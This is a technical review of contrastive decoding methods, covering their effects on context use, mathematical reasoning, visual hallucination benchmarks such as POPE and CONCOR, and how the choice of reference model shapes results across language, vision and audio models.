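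- If the two runs make similar predictions and the run without the document is confident, it uses the run without the document.
- Otherwise, if the run with the document has a clear favourite, it uses that run.
- If neither condition holds, it subtracts.

In the made-up example, the runs are similar and Gambon leads by 0.89 in the one without the document, so the first rule applies and Gambon remains the answer.

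On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding these rules to context-aware decoding raised average accuracy by 27.6 points on the three special sets and by 16.7 points on a broader collection of tests. Adding them to AdaCAD raised it by 13.8 and 10.9 points. The method subtracted at only 1–2% of tokens. Tao and Agrawal chose the settings for this model on the same special sets, which probably inflates those results, but they reused the settings unchanged for the other two models and still found improvements.

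In a smaller test on the same 8-billion-parameter model, with 100 examples per set, little of this depended on subtraction. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Set | Ordinary decoding with the document | The rules without subtraction | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document restates the answer | 83 | 85 | 85 |
| Document is misleading | 29 | 31 | 31 |
| Document supplies the answer | 64 | 62 | 62 |
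| Document has an altered answer (NQ-Swap) | 52 | 52 | 51 |

Removing subtraction changed accuracy by one point at most, and greedy decoding with the document was within two points of the full method on every set. Together with the large gains from restricting context-aware decoding, these results suggest that greedy decoding is the better default for this model when documents may or may not contradict what it learned in training. Context-aware decoding is still useful when the document should always override what the model learned, as in HICD's test with altered documents, where it gained almost 14 points.

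### Reasoning

O'Brien and Lewis subtracted a 1.5-billion-parameter model from LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. None of the models were instruction-tuned. The prompts for the mathematics and commonsense tests contained eight worked examples with written-out reasoning. The table shows the 65-billion-parameter model's accuracy with greedy decoding and with subtraction at α = 0.5.

| Test | What it asks for | Greedy decoding | Contrastive decoding |
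|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 51.0 | 56.8 |
| ASDiv | Simple word problems | 67.2 | 71.9 |
| AQuA | Algebra problems with five options | 33.3 | 36.9 |
| SVAMP | Simple word problems | 69.1 | 67.8 |
| MATH | Harder mathematics | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 77.5 | 77.1 |
| StrategyQA | Questions that combine several facts | 69.5 | 71.5 |
| HellaSwag | Ranking given continuations | 84.2 | 87.4 |
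| OpenBookQA | Ranking given answers to science questions | 60.0 | 57.8 |
| TriviaQA | Short factual answers | 72.2 | 69.9 |
| Arithmetic | Sums with numbers of up to four digits | 58.4 | 57.6 |

Contrastive decoding raised accuracy on GSM8K at every model size, by 3.6 points for the smallest model and 5 to 8 points for the others. On CommonsenseQA, it lowered the accuracy of all four models, including a 3.6-point drop for the 30-billion-parameter model.

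Subtracting a small general model lowers accuracy on TriviaQA, whereas subtracting a model trained to hallucinate has improved accuracy. The difference probably arises because the small general model also knows many common facts. O'Brien and Lewis checked the scoring and found that about half of the answers marked wrong were right, with or without subtraction. After a rough correction for these scoring errors, contrastive decoding was still about two points worse.

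In an ablation, O'Brien and Lewis removed the written-out reasoning from the GSM8K examples. Accuracy fell sharply under both methods, and subtraction gave no consistent improvement. They suggest that the problems become too hard for the large model as well, leaving little difference between the models for subtraction to amplify. They offer a similar explanation for MATH.

To find out what improved, the researchers classified errors on 100 GSM8K problems by hand. Missing steps fell from 22 to 20 and misunderstandings from 24 to 21, while arithmetic errors rose from 4 to 8. Total errors fell only from 54 to 52, so this sample is too small to explain the gain. In a larger comparison of 26,000 sampled solutions, subtraction made the model copy less from the question.

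Some of the improvement comes from the subtraction itself, not just the plausibility threshold. When the final answer is the most common one among 20 sampled solutions, LLaMA-65B solves 68.0% of GSM8K problems with ordinary sampling and 74.0% with contrastive decoding. Applying the threshold without subtraction improves the accuracy of single samples, but not of the most common answer among many.

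The gains from contrastive decoding depend on a suitable reference. When Chuang and colleagues subtracted LLaMA-7B's predictions from LLaMA-65B's, the larger model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 51.2% to 44.0%. Their own method, DoLa, which subtracts predictions from an earlier layer of the same model, raised accuracy from 51.2% to 54.0%. It gave smaller gains for the 13- and 33-billion-parameter models and none for LLaMA-7B.

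Evidence on instruction-tuned models is thin. O'Brien and Lewis tested only one, the 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5. Its GSM8K accuracy rose from 16.4% to 17.1% at α = 0.5 and to 17.4% at α = 1, although its fine-tuning had included that dataset. Tang and colleagues tested Qwen3 reasoning models, but they used a different reference and subtracted only at selected steps, so their results don't settle whether subtracting a small model also helps models trained to reason.

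## Do the gains against visual hallucination come from the subtraction?

The gains from Visual Contrastive Decoding, the best-known method, mostly don't come from the subtraction. It scores well on a popular yes/no test largely because it makes models answer "yes" more often and makes their sampling less random, and neither effect requires a better reading of the picture. The evidence is better for Self-Introspective Decoding and AvisC, which remove part of the image inside the model. Their subtraction does tend to favour objects that are in the picture. But in independent tests, Self-Introspective Decoding has gained little or nothing over greedy decoding, and the three studies that examine these methods most closely don't compare AvisC with greedy decoding.

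### How the four methods damage the picture

A vision-language model contains an image encoder, which turns a picture into a series of vectors called image tokens. The language model takes these as input along with the words of the question. LLaVA-1.5, which most of these studies use, encodes each picture as 576 image tokens. All four methods run the model a second time, impaired in some way, and subtract the result, usually at α = 1 and with a plausibility threshold of 0.1.

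| Method | What the reference run works with |
|---|---|
| Visual Contrastive Decoding | The picture under random noise |
| Instruction Contrastive Decoding | The intact picture and a misleading instruction |
| Self-Introspective Decoding | Only the image tokens that receive the least attention |
| AvisC | Only the image tokens that receive the most attention |

Leng and colleagues chose noise because it made models more often hallucinate common objects and objects that usually appear beside those in the picture. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding*, found the same pattern when they told a model that it was "a confused object detector". In their example, InstructBLIP wrongly reports a person and a fork in a picture of a dog.

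In *Self-Introspective Decoding*, Huo, Xu and colleagues (2024) objected that both kinds of damage are crude. The damage can disturb predictions unrelated to the hallucination, and models often refuse to act as a confused detector when asked for a caption. Their method ranks the image tokens by how much attention they receive in an early layer, and passes only the lowest-ranked ones to the later layers. If the question is about a cup in the foreground, mostly background remains. The reference run still has some visual context, so its mistakes should fit the scene. It also takes less compute than a full second run, because the later layers process fewer tokens.

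AvisC does nearly the reverse. It keeps the image tokens that receive far more attention than average and sets the rest to zero. *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees* (2024), which introduced the method, calls these "blind tokens" and argues that they lead to hallucinations by drawing attention away from more useful ones. Both methods could work in principle, even though one subtracts the least attended tokens and the other the most attended, because a reference only has to lower the true object's score by more than the false one's.

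### What the tests count

Most of the reported gains were measured on POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" For half of the questions, the object is in the image. For the other half, POPE chooses an absent object in one of three ways: at random, from the most common objects, or from those that often appear together with the objects in the image. The last way, called adversarial, is the hardest. Leng and colleagues used 27,000 questions about images from three datasets (COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA).

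CHAIR instead scores captions by comparing the objects they mention with those that people have marked in the picture. One version of the score is the share of captions that mention at least one absent object, and the other is the share of object mentions that are wrong. Lower is better for both. CHAIR covers only the 80 kinds of object in COCO and a fixed list of their synonyms, so it does not count any other invented object.

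Visual Contrastive Decoding raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on COCO over plain sampling, from 83.3% to 87.7% on the random questions and from 79.0% to 80.9% on the adversarial ones. Leng and colleagues attributed the gains to weaker biases from the training data and a closer link between the answers and the picture. But the model mainly got better at confirming objects that were there, and a slightly larger share of its "yes" answers was wrong.

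### More "yes" answers

Yin, Si and Wang followed this up in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (NeurIPS 2025). They used greedy decoding, which removes sampling randomness from the comparison, and invented two sham methods that have nothing to do with hallucination. The first adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the question. The second changes the answer to "yes" whenever the model gives "yes" and "no" similar probabilities.

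The table shows accuracy for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, with the share of "yes" answers in brackets.

| Method | COCO, random | COCO, adversarial | GQA, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1% (39%) | 83.6% (43%) | 80.9% (54%) |
| Visual Contrastive Decoding | 88.6% (46%) | 81.9% (53%) | 78.0% (63%) |
| Self-Introspective Decoding | 87.9% (42%) | 82.3% (48%) | 79.9% (58%) |
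| Sham: extra instruction | 87.6% (40%) | 83.7% (44%) | 80.5% (56%) |
| Sham: close calls become "yes" | 89.6% (44%) | 83.6% (50%) | 76.4% (66%) |

Both real methods made "yes" answers more common on every question set. This helped on the random COCO questions, where the model had answered "yes" too rarely, and hurt on the adversarial GQA questions, where it already answered "yes" too often. The second sham method had the same pattern of gains and losses, and it beat both real methods on the two COCO sets.

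The accuracy scores do not reflect how much hallucination increased. Exactly half of the objects are present, so the share of absent objects that the model wrongly reports as present equals the "yes" share minus accuracy plus 50 percentage points. On the random COCO questions, this share rose from 2.1% with greedy decoding to 7.8% with Visual Contrastive Decoding. Accuracy still improved, but only because the model also correctly reported more of the objects that were present (85% instead of 76%). On the adversarial GQA questions, the share of absent objects reported as present rose from 23% to 35%.

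Yin and colleagues traced the push towards "yes" to the reference. With a noisy picture, LLaVA-1.5 said "yes" to only 28% of the random COCO questions, down from 39% with the original. A model tends to answer "no" when it can't detect an object, and subtracting the reference penalizes that "no", which pushes the final answer towards "yes". So, at least on this test, the noise did not produce the invented objects that the method needs to subtract.

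A counting question shows the same problem. LLaVA-1.5 wrongly counted four uncut fruits in a picture. As the noise increased, its answer fell to three, then two, then zero. The noise hid the fruits but didn't make the original mistake more likely, and Visual Contrastive Decoding still gave four as the answer. Yin and colleagues suggest that the model actually had trouble recognising what "uncut" looks like, which adding noise doesn't expose.

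They also argue that these methods help only until the answers are balanced between "yes" and "no", but accuracy can fall before that point. On the adversarial COCO questions, Self-Introspective Decoding raised the "yes" share from 42.6% to 47.9%, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points because the additional "yes" answers were wrong more often than right. Adding "yes" answers helps only if "yes" is correct for most of the questions on which the model was nearly undecided.

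### Can the subtraction tell true objects from false ones?

A shift towards "yes" could still be useful if it were stronger for objects that are present. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues tested this in July 2026 in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They put 9,000 POPE questions about COCO images to LLaVA-1.5-7B and looked at its "yes" answers, of which about 3,450 were right and 260 were hallucinations.

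For each question, they measured how much the subtraction changes the margin between "yes" and "no". In the table, a positive change is a push towards "yes". The last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination is pushed less towards "yes" than a randomly chosen correct answer. This would be 50% if the method did not distinguish between hallucinations and correct answers.

| Method | Push on hallucinations | Push on correct answers | Telling them apart |
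|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Contrastive Decoding | +3.32 | +3.60 | 52% |
| Instruction Contrastive Decoding | −0.17 | −0.06 | 64% |
| Self-Introspective Decoding | +1.61 | +3.11 | 69% |

Visual Contrastive Decoding pushed 96.5% of the hallucinations further towards "yes", and it pushed correct answers about as hard. Instruction Contrastive Decoding pushed in the right direction, but far too weakly to overcome the model's typical lead of 3.16 for "yes". The reference run in Instruction Contrastive Decoding uses the intact picture, so most of the visual information is present in both runs and cancels in the subtraction.

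To locate the problem in the network, Bendre and colleagues repeated the measurement at all 33 stages of the calculation. They applied the model's final output step to each intermediate result, which gives the answer the model would have reached if it had stopped there. They also trained simple classifiers on these results, which could identify whether the object was in the picture by layer 8 and which answers would be hallucinations by layer 12. The push from Visual Contrastive Decoding was negligible before layer 12 and peaked at layer 19, where it favoured the hallucinated "yes" by 17.9. Later layers undid most of this. So the model had the information needed for a selective correction, but the difference between the two runs didn't reflect it at any layer.

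To check the test, the researchers built an artificial push that was selective by design, and it scored 88%. The test would also have detected a selective effect about a tenth as large as the pushes in the table, so the result for Visual Contrastive Decoding isn't due to an insensitive measurement.

The simplest control adds the same number to the margin of every question. With the best constant, 0.84 in favour of "yes", accuracy was 86.86%, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding, 85.04% for Visual Contrastive Decoding and 85.89% for Self-Introspective Decoding. Bendre and colleagues chose this constant on the same questions they scored it on, but the advantage from fitting a single number to 9,000 questions should be small. They also replaced each method's push on each question with that method's average push, which doesn't require choosing a constant. Accuracy rose to 86.48% for Visual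 Contrastive Decoding and 86.43% for Self-Introspective Decoding, so the variation in the pushes from question to question had lowered accuracy overall.

The paper's conclusion that the subtraction has no connection with hallucination goes too far for Self-Introspective Decoding. The method pushed correct answers nearly twice as much as hallucinations, and 69% is clearly above chance. Bendre and colleagues discount this because whether an answer is a hallucination explains less than 3% of the variation in the push. But that figure would be low in any case, because only 7% of the "yes" answers were hallucinations. The method does seem to pick up something about the picture, although it also pushes indiscriminately towards "yes".

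### Less random sampling

The push towards "yes" can't explain every gain. In Leng and colleagues' results, InstructBLIP's accuracy on the random COCO questions rose from 80.7% to 84.5%, even though its share of "yes" answers fell from about 48% to 45%. The more likely explanation is that the model's sampling had become less random.

Yin and colleagues illustrate this by asking LLaVA-1.5 whether there is a cell phone in a picture that contains none. The model gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Greedy decoding therefore always answers correctly, while plain sampling is wrong 8.8% of the time. With β = 0.1, the plausibility threshold removes every token below 9.12%, including "yes", so sampling is also always correct, even without subtracting the reference.

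The next table gives accuracy for LLaVA-1.5-7B. All rows except the last use sampling.

| Method | COCO, random | COCO, adversarial | GQA, random | GQA, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 83.6 | 80.2 | 83.8 | 75.1 |
| Threshold without subtraction | 85.4 | 81.8 | 85.4 | 76.3 |
| Visual Contrastive Decoding | 87.8 | 81.1 | 86.6 | 76.4 |
| Instruction Contrastive Decoding | 85.4 | 81.8 | 85.2 | 75.8 |
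| Self-Introspective Decoding | 86.6 | 80.9 | 84.9 | 76.3 |
| Greedy decoding | 87.1 | 83.6 | 89.4 | 80.9 |

The threshold alone improves accuracy by 1.2 to 1.8 points. On the adversarial questions, that is within 0.1 points of the best of the three methods. On the random COCO questions, it accounts for less than half of the 4.2 points gained by Visual Contrastive Decoding, so Yin and colleagues' claim that it explains nearly all of the gains is too strong. The rest of the gain came with a rise in "yes" answers from 40% to 46%, on questions where answering "yes" more often improves accuracy.

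Greedy decoding is the more important comparison. It beats every sampled method in the table except Visual Contrastive Decoding on the random COCO questions, and it needs only one run of the model.

On COCO, Instruction Contrastive Decoding has exactly the same accuracy and share of "yes" answers as the threshold alone. The same is true for this model on all three sets of A-OKVQA questions. Either the subtraction didn't change the balance of answers on any of these sets, or a technical error kept it from having any effect in these runs. The results are therefore little evidence of how well the method works.

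Huo and colleagues had already measured in 2024 how much these methods rely on the threshold. Without it, Visual Contrastive Decoding scored 83.3% on the random COCO questions and Instruction Contrastive Decoding 82.7%, both below plain sampling at 84.9%. Their own method, Self-Introspective Decoding, still reached 87.2%, which they took as evidence that its reference adds less noise than the others. With greedy decoding, it also improved accuracy on the adversarial questions from 79.3% to 83.3%. This gain is doubtful, however, because Yin and colleagues found a loss of 1.3 points with the same model on the same kind of questions.

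### Captions

Captions avoid the problem of "yes" answers, because the model has to name the objects itself. Bendre and colleagues asked three models to describe 500 COCO images in detail. The table gives the share of captions that mention at least one object not in the image, with β = 0.1 wherever there is a threshold.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
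| Visual Contrastive Decoding | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Self-Introspective Decoding | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Threshold without subtraction | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding did best on all three models. On the two newer models, adding subtraction to the threshold made captions worse by 3.5 to 6 points. On LLaVA-1.5, Self-Introspective Decoding did slightly better than the threshold alone. But with 500 captions, scores near 50% have a standard error of about 2 points, so that difference could easily be chance.

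In another control, Bendre and colleagues replaced the logit gaps with random numbers that had the same average and spread. With noise matched to Visual Contrastive Decoding, 51.4% of LLaVA-1.5's captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, compared with 57.2% for the real method. With noise matched to Self-Introspective Decoding, the figure was 51.5%, about the same as for the real method. Random numbers that small don't change much, so this control is close to using the threshold alone, and Visual Contrastive Decoding did worse than that.

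Yin and colleagues reached the same conclusion with greedy decoding throughout. The share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an absent object rose from 21.6% to 25.4% with Visual Contrastive Decoding and to 24.9% with Self-Introspective Decoding. (These scores are much lower than the ones above, perhaps because the captions were shorter and gave the model fewer chances to go wrong. Scores from different studies are therefore not comparable.)

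At β = 0.1, the threshold moves sampling only part of the way toward greedy decoding. Bendre and colleagues measured the overlap between sampled and greedy answers as the share of all distinct tokens in either answer that appear in both. For LLaVA-1.5, the overlap was 0.34 without the threshold, 0.41 at β = 0.1 and 0.97 at β = 1.

### CONCOR compares objects at one fixed position

Chen and colleagues agree that the usual scores are misleading but draw a different conclusion about the methods. A final score mixes the effects of the subtraction, the threshold, the tendency to say "yes" and the wording of the rest of the text, so their benchmark CONCOR, published in November 2026, measures the subtraction separately.

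In CONCOR, the model gets one of 2,000 COCO images and has to pick which of five objects is visible. Only one is in the picture. The false options are an object that often appears with something in the picture, one that fits the scene as a whole, one that doesn't fit it, and one chosen at random. For a picture with a backpack, they were a person, a dining table, a zebra and a sink. A person is a plausible answer because 90% of the COCO images with a backpack also show one.

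The model answers with a letter from A to E. The researchers read the logits for the five letters from both runs before the threshold removes anything. They repeat each question five times with the objects in different positions, so that a preference for one letter averages out. The margin they calculate is

logit gap of the true object − average logit gap of the false objects

which is the rule from the first section, applied to one true object and several false ones. A positive margin means that the subtraction helps the true object against the average false one.

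The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B at α = 1. An image counts as correct if the model gets at least three of its five versions right. The last two columns are numbers of images.

| Method | Average margin | Cases with a positive margin | Accuracy | Errors corrected | Errors introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | – | – | 71.1% | – | – |
| Visual Contrastive Decoding | −0.03 | 41.6% | 69.2% | 62 | 100 |
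| Instruction Contrastive Decoding | 0.39 | 93.6% | 77.5% | 135 | 8 |
| Self-Introspective Decoding | 1.28 | 74.7% | 81.5% | 288 | 81 |
| AvisC | 3.25 | 98.3% | 83.1% | 255 | 15 |

Visual Contrastive Decoding again comes out badly, favouring the true object in fewer than half of the cases. AvisC does so almost always. Self-Introspective Decoding corrects the most errors but also introduces many, because its effect is strong in both directions. (These differences also determine which methods benefit from a larger α.)

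AvisC shows why only changes in the gap between logits matter. On the questions it corrected, it raised the true object's logit by 17.4 on average and the strongest false object's by 16.2. The true object gained 1.3 on the false one, although the false object's increase alone would suggest that the method makes hallucination much worse.

The ranking by average margin stayed the same with images from two other datasets and when the researchers removed some object labels to imitate incomplete annotation. Across two LLaVA-1.5 and two InstructBLIP models, AvisC favoured the true object in at least 92% of cases with one right answer. Instruction Contrastive Decoding was far less reliable. Its rate fell to 5.6% on the 13-billion-parameter InstructBLIP, where it also lowered accuracy from 21.8% to 12.8%.

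### A positive margin doesn't always mean a correction

A reference can produce a positive margin without containing any information about the error. If the damaged run gives all five letters the same logit, then at α = 1 the subtraction doubles every difference between the base logits. If the true object led a false one by 2, it now leads by 4. In a choice between these two, sampling would pick the wrong one 2% of the time instead of 12%. But the model's first choice stays the same, so greedy decoding would give the same answers.

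Such a reference would have a positive margin whenever the base model already prefers the true object to the average false one, which is probably most of the time. The 98.3% for AvisC therefore doesn't mean that it would correct 98.3% of errors, or even any errors, under greedy decoding. All of CONCOR's accuracy figures come from sampling, so part of the improvement from 71.1% to 83.1% may again come from less random answers. A greedy baseline would show how large that part is.

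The same question applies to CONCOR's results on POPE. Chen and colleagues point out that only AvisC improved answers about both present and absent objects. It recognised 76.0% of the objects that were present, up from 74.4%, and wrongly reported 7.0% of the absent ones, down from 8.1%. Less random sampling can produce both improvements because it reduces accidental errors of both kinds, whereas a bias towards "yes" alone cannot. AvisC's overall accuracy of 84.5% is also a percentage point below what Bendre and colleagues measured for greedy decoding with the same model and the same kind of questions. The two studies may differ in their details, but the comparison gives little reason to think AvisC has a large advantage over greedy decoding.

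The explanation works less well for Self-Introspective Decoding, which overturned 81 correct answers in CONCOR, something a flat reference would rarely do. Its reference evidently gives higher probability to some objects than to others. The method needs those to be the wrong objects, and they often are, but not always.

### Wording changes later hallucinations

A method that favours the true object at one position can still make a whole caption worse. AvisC had the best margin in CONCOR, but on the captions of another benchmark, AMBER, it slightly increased the share with a hallucination, from 46.4% to 48.0%. Visual Contrastive Decoding left that share unchanged, while Self-Introspective Decoding reduced it to 39.0% and Instruction Contrastive Decoding to 40.2%. The baseline was again a form of sampling.

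Chen and colleagues looked for the cause in the words around object names. The subtraction affects every token, including adjectives, numbers and expressions such as "next to". With all the methods they tested, captions used more of these descriptive words.

To test whether this matters, the researchers took 120 captions whose first sentence contained no hallucination. They added one of two short passages, neither of which mentioned a new object, and let the model continue. One passage was neutral, and the other called the scene "bright, colorful, clear, vivid" and listed some colours. The model mentioned an absent object in 20.0% of continuations after the neutral passage and 31.7% after the descriptive one, even though the researchers had cut the continuations to the same length.

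The share of object mentions that were wrong hardly changed (23.7% and 24.1%), but the number of objects mentioned rose from 135 to 195. More descriptive wording led the model to name more objects, so more captions contained at least one error. A score that counts captions with any hallucination therefore penalizes a method that makes the model name more objects, even if the model is no less reliable about each one.

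In a second experiment, the researchers swapped only the beginnings of captions. When ordinary decoding continued an ordinary beginning, the hallucination rate was 21.3%. The rate rose to 23.3% with beginnings from AvisC and to about 22.5% with beginnings from the other three methods. Altered wording early in a caption therefore does lead to more errors later, but the increase is only one or two percentage points.

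### Do the studies contradict each other?

The three studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. All three find that Visual Contrastive Decoding doesn't reliably favour true objects, and neither Yin and colleagues nor Bendre and colleagues tested AvisC, the method that does best in CONCOR. The remaining disagreement is about Self-Introspective Decoding.

Bendre and colleagues took the ten most likely tokens at each step of a caption and counted how often the logit gap was positive or negative for those that name objects. The gaps for real and hallucinated objects mostly had the same sign, so Bendre and colleagues concluded that the subtraction doesn't distinguish between them. But the sign of a single gap means nothing, as AvisC shows. The subtraction does distinguish between them if real objects have larger gaps than hallucinated ones, and the averages in their results are enough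 to check this.

| Average gap of real objects minus average gap of hallucinated ones | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Contrastive Decoding | +0.05 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| Instruction Contrastive Decoding | 0.00 | +0.01 | −0.05 |
| Self-Introspective Decoding | +0.70 | +0.34 | +0.66 |

This measure is rougher than CONCOR's margin because it pools tokens from different steps and pictures, but two of the methods show the same pattern on both. Visual Contrastive Decoding makes practically no distinction between real and hallucinated objects, and Self-Introspective Decoding favours real objects on all three models. The advantage that CONCOR found for Instruction Contrastive Decoding on LLaVA-1.5-7B doesn't appear in captions.

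The studies also measure different things. CONCOR measures whether the subtraction moves a choice in the right direction, while the other two test whether the final output is better than with simpler decoding. Self-Introspective Decoding can move choices in the right direction without improving the output, as it does on captions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where 29.6% contain an absent object with the method and 22.8% with greedy decoding. Someone who wants fewer hallucinations from these models should therefore try greedy decoding first.

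All of this evidence comes from models with at most 13 billion parameters, and most of them are old. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP date from 2023. Bendre and colleagues did their layer-by-layer analysis only on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The safety tests with Qwen3-VL-32B are a reason not to generalise too far. In those tests, subtracting a noisy picture helped the model respond correctly to more unsafe scenes in conversation without losing accuracy on safe ones, which a uniform shift towards one answer wouldn't do.

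Newer methods try to choose more carefully what to perturb. Xiao and Zhou (2026), in *MACD*, agree that random noise can miss what causes a hallucination. Their method, for models that answer questions about videos, detects the objects in each frame and covers them with adjustable masks. It then strengthens the masks that make the user's question hardest for the model to predict, on the theory that these hide the evidence it needs. They report fewer hallucinations with several recent models, including Qwen3-VL-2B and InternVL3-8B. A reference like this should lower the true object's score more selectively than noise does. But the decoding rule still includes α and a plausibility threshold, so the gains are evidence for the masks only to the extent that they exceed the gains from greedy decoding and from the threshold alone.

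## How much depends on which reference is subtracted, and from which model?

Both choices matter a great deal. Subtracting a 1.5-billion-parameter model from LLaMA-65B raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, by almost six points, but subtracting a fully trained 7-billion-parameter model lowered it slightly. Among audio models, the same method added 13 points to one model's score on a test and only one point to another's. Most of these differences fit the rule that the reference has to make the same mistakes as the base model, but more strongly. This rule is easier to apply after an experiment than before, because researchers rarely know in advance which mistakes two models share.

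### Smaller references work better, up to a point

Li and colleagues paired GPT-2 models of different sizes with each other, and did the same with OPT models. Diversity and MAUVE improved as the size gap between base and reference grew, and the best pair in each family was the largest model with the smallest one subtracted. (Larger base models tend to write better text anyway, so this may overstate the effect of the gap.)

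The text got worse when the reference was larger than the base. The subtraction then favours tokens to which the weaker model assigns a higher probability than the stronger one does, which amplifies the weaker model's faults. Using the same model in both roles gave highly repetitive text. In the pure log-ratio, identical models give every token the same score, unless the reference has a different temperature or is given less of the text.

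A reference can also be too weak. Li and colleagues tried using a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the two before it, as the reference. The resulting text had a MAUVE score of 0.73, whereas GPT-2 XL scored between 0.87 and 0.91 using nucleus sampling without a reference. They conclude that a trigram model makes too many mistakes of its own to single out those of the base model.

The summarization test in the same paper failed for the opposite reason: the small model made too few mistakes to be worth subtracting.

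Language models of very different sizes share some faults, such as repetition. With greedy decoding, 71% of the four-token sequences in GPT-2 XL's text were repeats, as were 40% of those from the much larger GPT-3 Davinci. The reference doesn't need to come from the same developer as the model it is subtracted from. Subtracting GPT-2 small from GPT-J, which another organisation had trained on different data, gave a MAUVE of 0.93 and a diversity of 0.91.

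Li and colleagues also trained a reference model to repeat itself as the base model does. They had GPT-2 XL continue Wikipedia prompts with beam search, which produces a lot of repetition, and trained the reference on the output. Compared with subtracting GPT-2 small, subtracting this reference raised diversity in all three domains, most for stories (from 0.83 to 0.91). MAUVE stayed the same for news and fell slightly in the other two domains (from 0.94 to 0.90 for stories). The text was less repetitive but not more human-like overall.

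Size was not the only handicap in the main 2022 tests, since much of the gain in the coherence score came from shortening the reference's prompt. (The paper's appendix prints identical scores for restoring the full prompt and for removing the plausibility threshold. The threshold scores are probably a copying error, since the main text reports a MAUVE of 0.01 for that test.)

### Early checkpoints, small models and bad examples

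O'Brien and Lewis made the most direct comparison of references for reasoning. The table shows LLaMA-65B's accuracy on GSM8K at α = 0.5.

| Reference subtracted from LLaMA-65B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 51.0% |
| Small model (1.5 billion parameters) | 56.8% |
| LLaMA-7B, 10% of the way through training | 57.0% |
| LLaMA-7B, 23% of the way through training | 56.8% |
| LLaMA-7B, fully trained | 49.9% |
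| LLaMA-65B, shown wrong worked examples | 52.0% |
| Small model and wrong examples combined | 54.7% |

The three LLaMA-7B references are the same size, so parameter count can't explain why two of them helped and one didn't. The one-point drop with the fully trained reference could be chance, but Chuang and colleagues found a seven-point drop with the same pair of models, so a fully trained LLaMA-7B seems to be a bad choice of reference.

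O'Brien and Lewis collected incorrect solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model and put them in the reference's prompt in place of correct ones. Subtracting this reference improved accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.6 points across four sizes of base model. The prompt evidently didn't weaken the reference enough, since LLaMA-65B still solved 41.3% of the problems with incorrect solutions in its prompt, compared with 13.5% when the examples contained no written-out reasoning.

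A reference's test score is nevertheless a poor guide to its usefulness. The fully trained LLaMA-7B solves only 10.7% of these problems, far fewer than LLaMA-65B with wrong examples, but subtracting the 7B model worked no better. A final answer depends on many tokens, and two models can agree on nearly all of them and still reach different answers.

Early checkpoints were also the best references in *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling*, where a model of about 100 million parameters generated training text for new models. The study also tested models 10 to 100 times smaller, and the base model with attention dropout, which randomly disables part of the attention calculation. The table gives the average relative improvement over models trained only on the original text, using the best of four settings for each type of reference.

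| How the extra training text was generated | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2.96% |
| Sampling from the 200 most likely tokens | 3.65% |
| Subtracting the base model with 70% dropout | 3.29% |
| Subtracting a model 20 times smaller | 3.55% |
| Subtracting a checkpoint from step 500 | 4.90% |

Only the early checkpoint, the earliest one tested, clearly beat sampling without a reference. Among the small models, however, the best was 20 times smaller than the base model rather than 100 times smaller, which again suggests that a reference can be too weak.

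### Early layers can be too vague

DoLa's reference, an early layer of the base model, has a different problem, which is that its predictions are much more uncertain than the full model's. *PruneCD* reports an average entropy, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly, of 11.75 for the early layers and 1.37 for the full model. If these figures use natural logarithms, the early layers were as uncertain as a choice among about 127,000 equally likely tokens, compared with about four for the full model.

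A reference this flat can do little to change the top choice, which may be why DoLa made almost no difference to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the tests of summaries and altered documents. The reference can't be this flat in every model, because DoLa clearly changed the older LLaMA models' answers to TruthfulQA.

The proposed remedy is to skip some layers but keep the rest of the network, including the late stages that sharpen the prediction. The resulting reference is worse than the full model but still gives some tokens clearly higher probability than others. Its 25 most likely tokens also overlap much more with the full model's than an early layer's do, so its scores can distinguish between the likely candidates.

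### The same methods on three audio models

The base model matters as much as the reference. Chen and colleagues found large differences between image models in CONCOR, and Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models*, looked for the cause of such differences in models that answer questions about recordings. They tested four references:

- **No audio:** the model gets the question without the recording.
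- **Noisy audio:** the model gets the recording with added noise.
- **Ignore instruction:** the model gets an instruction such as "Ignore Audio", but only at steps where the base model is uncertain.
- **Early layer:** this is DoLa.

The first three use the equivalent of α = 1, and DoLa uses the pure log-ratio. All the tests are multiple-choice. SAKURA's questions cover animals, emotions, the speaker's gender and the language spoken, while those in MMAU and MMAR require more reasoning. The baseline is greedy decoding, so any gains can't come from making sampling less random.

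| Model and test | Greedy | No audio | Noisy audio | Ignore instruction | Early layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, SAKURA | 69.6 | 82.7 | 77.6 | 76.6 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, MMAU | 67.8 | 71.6 | 70.4 | 64.6 | 69.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, MMAR | 45.1 | 54.3 | 53.1 | 39.8 | 51.6 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio, SAKURA | 75.0 | 76.1 | 78.1 | 73.7 | 70.9 |
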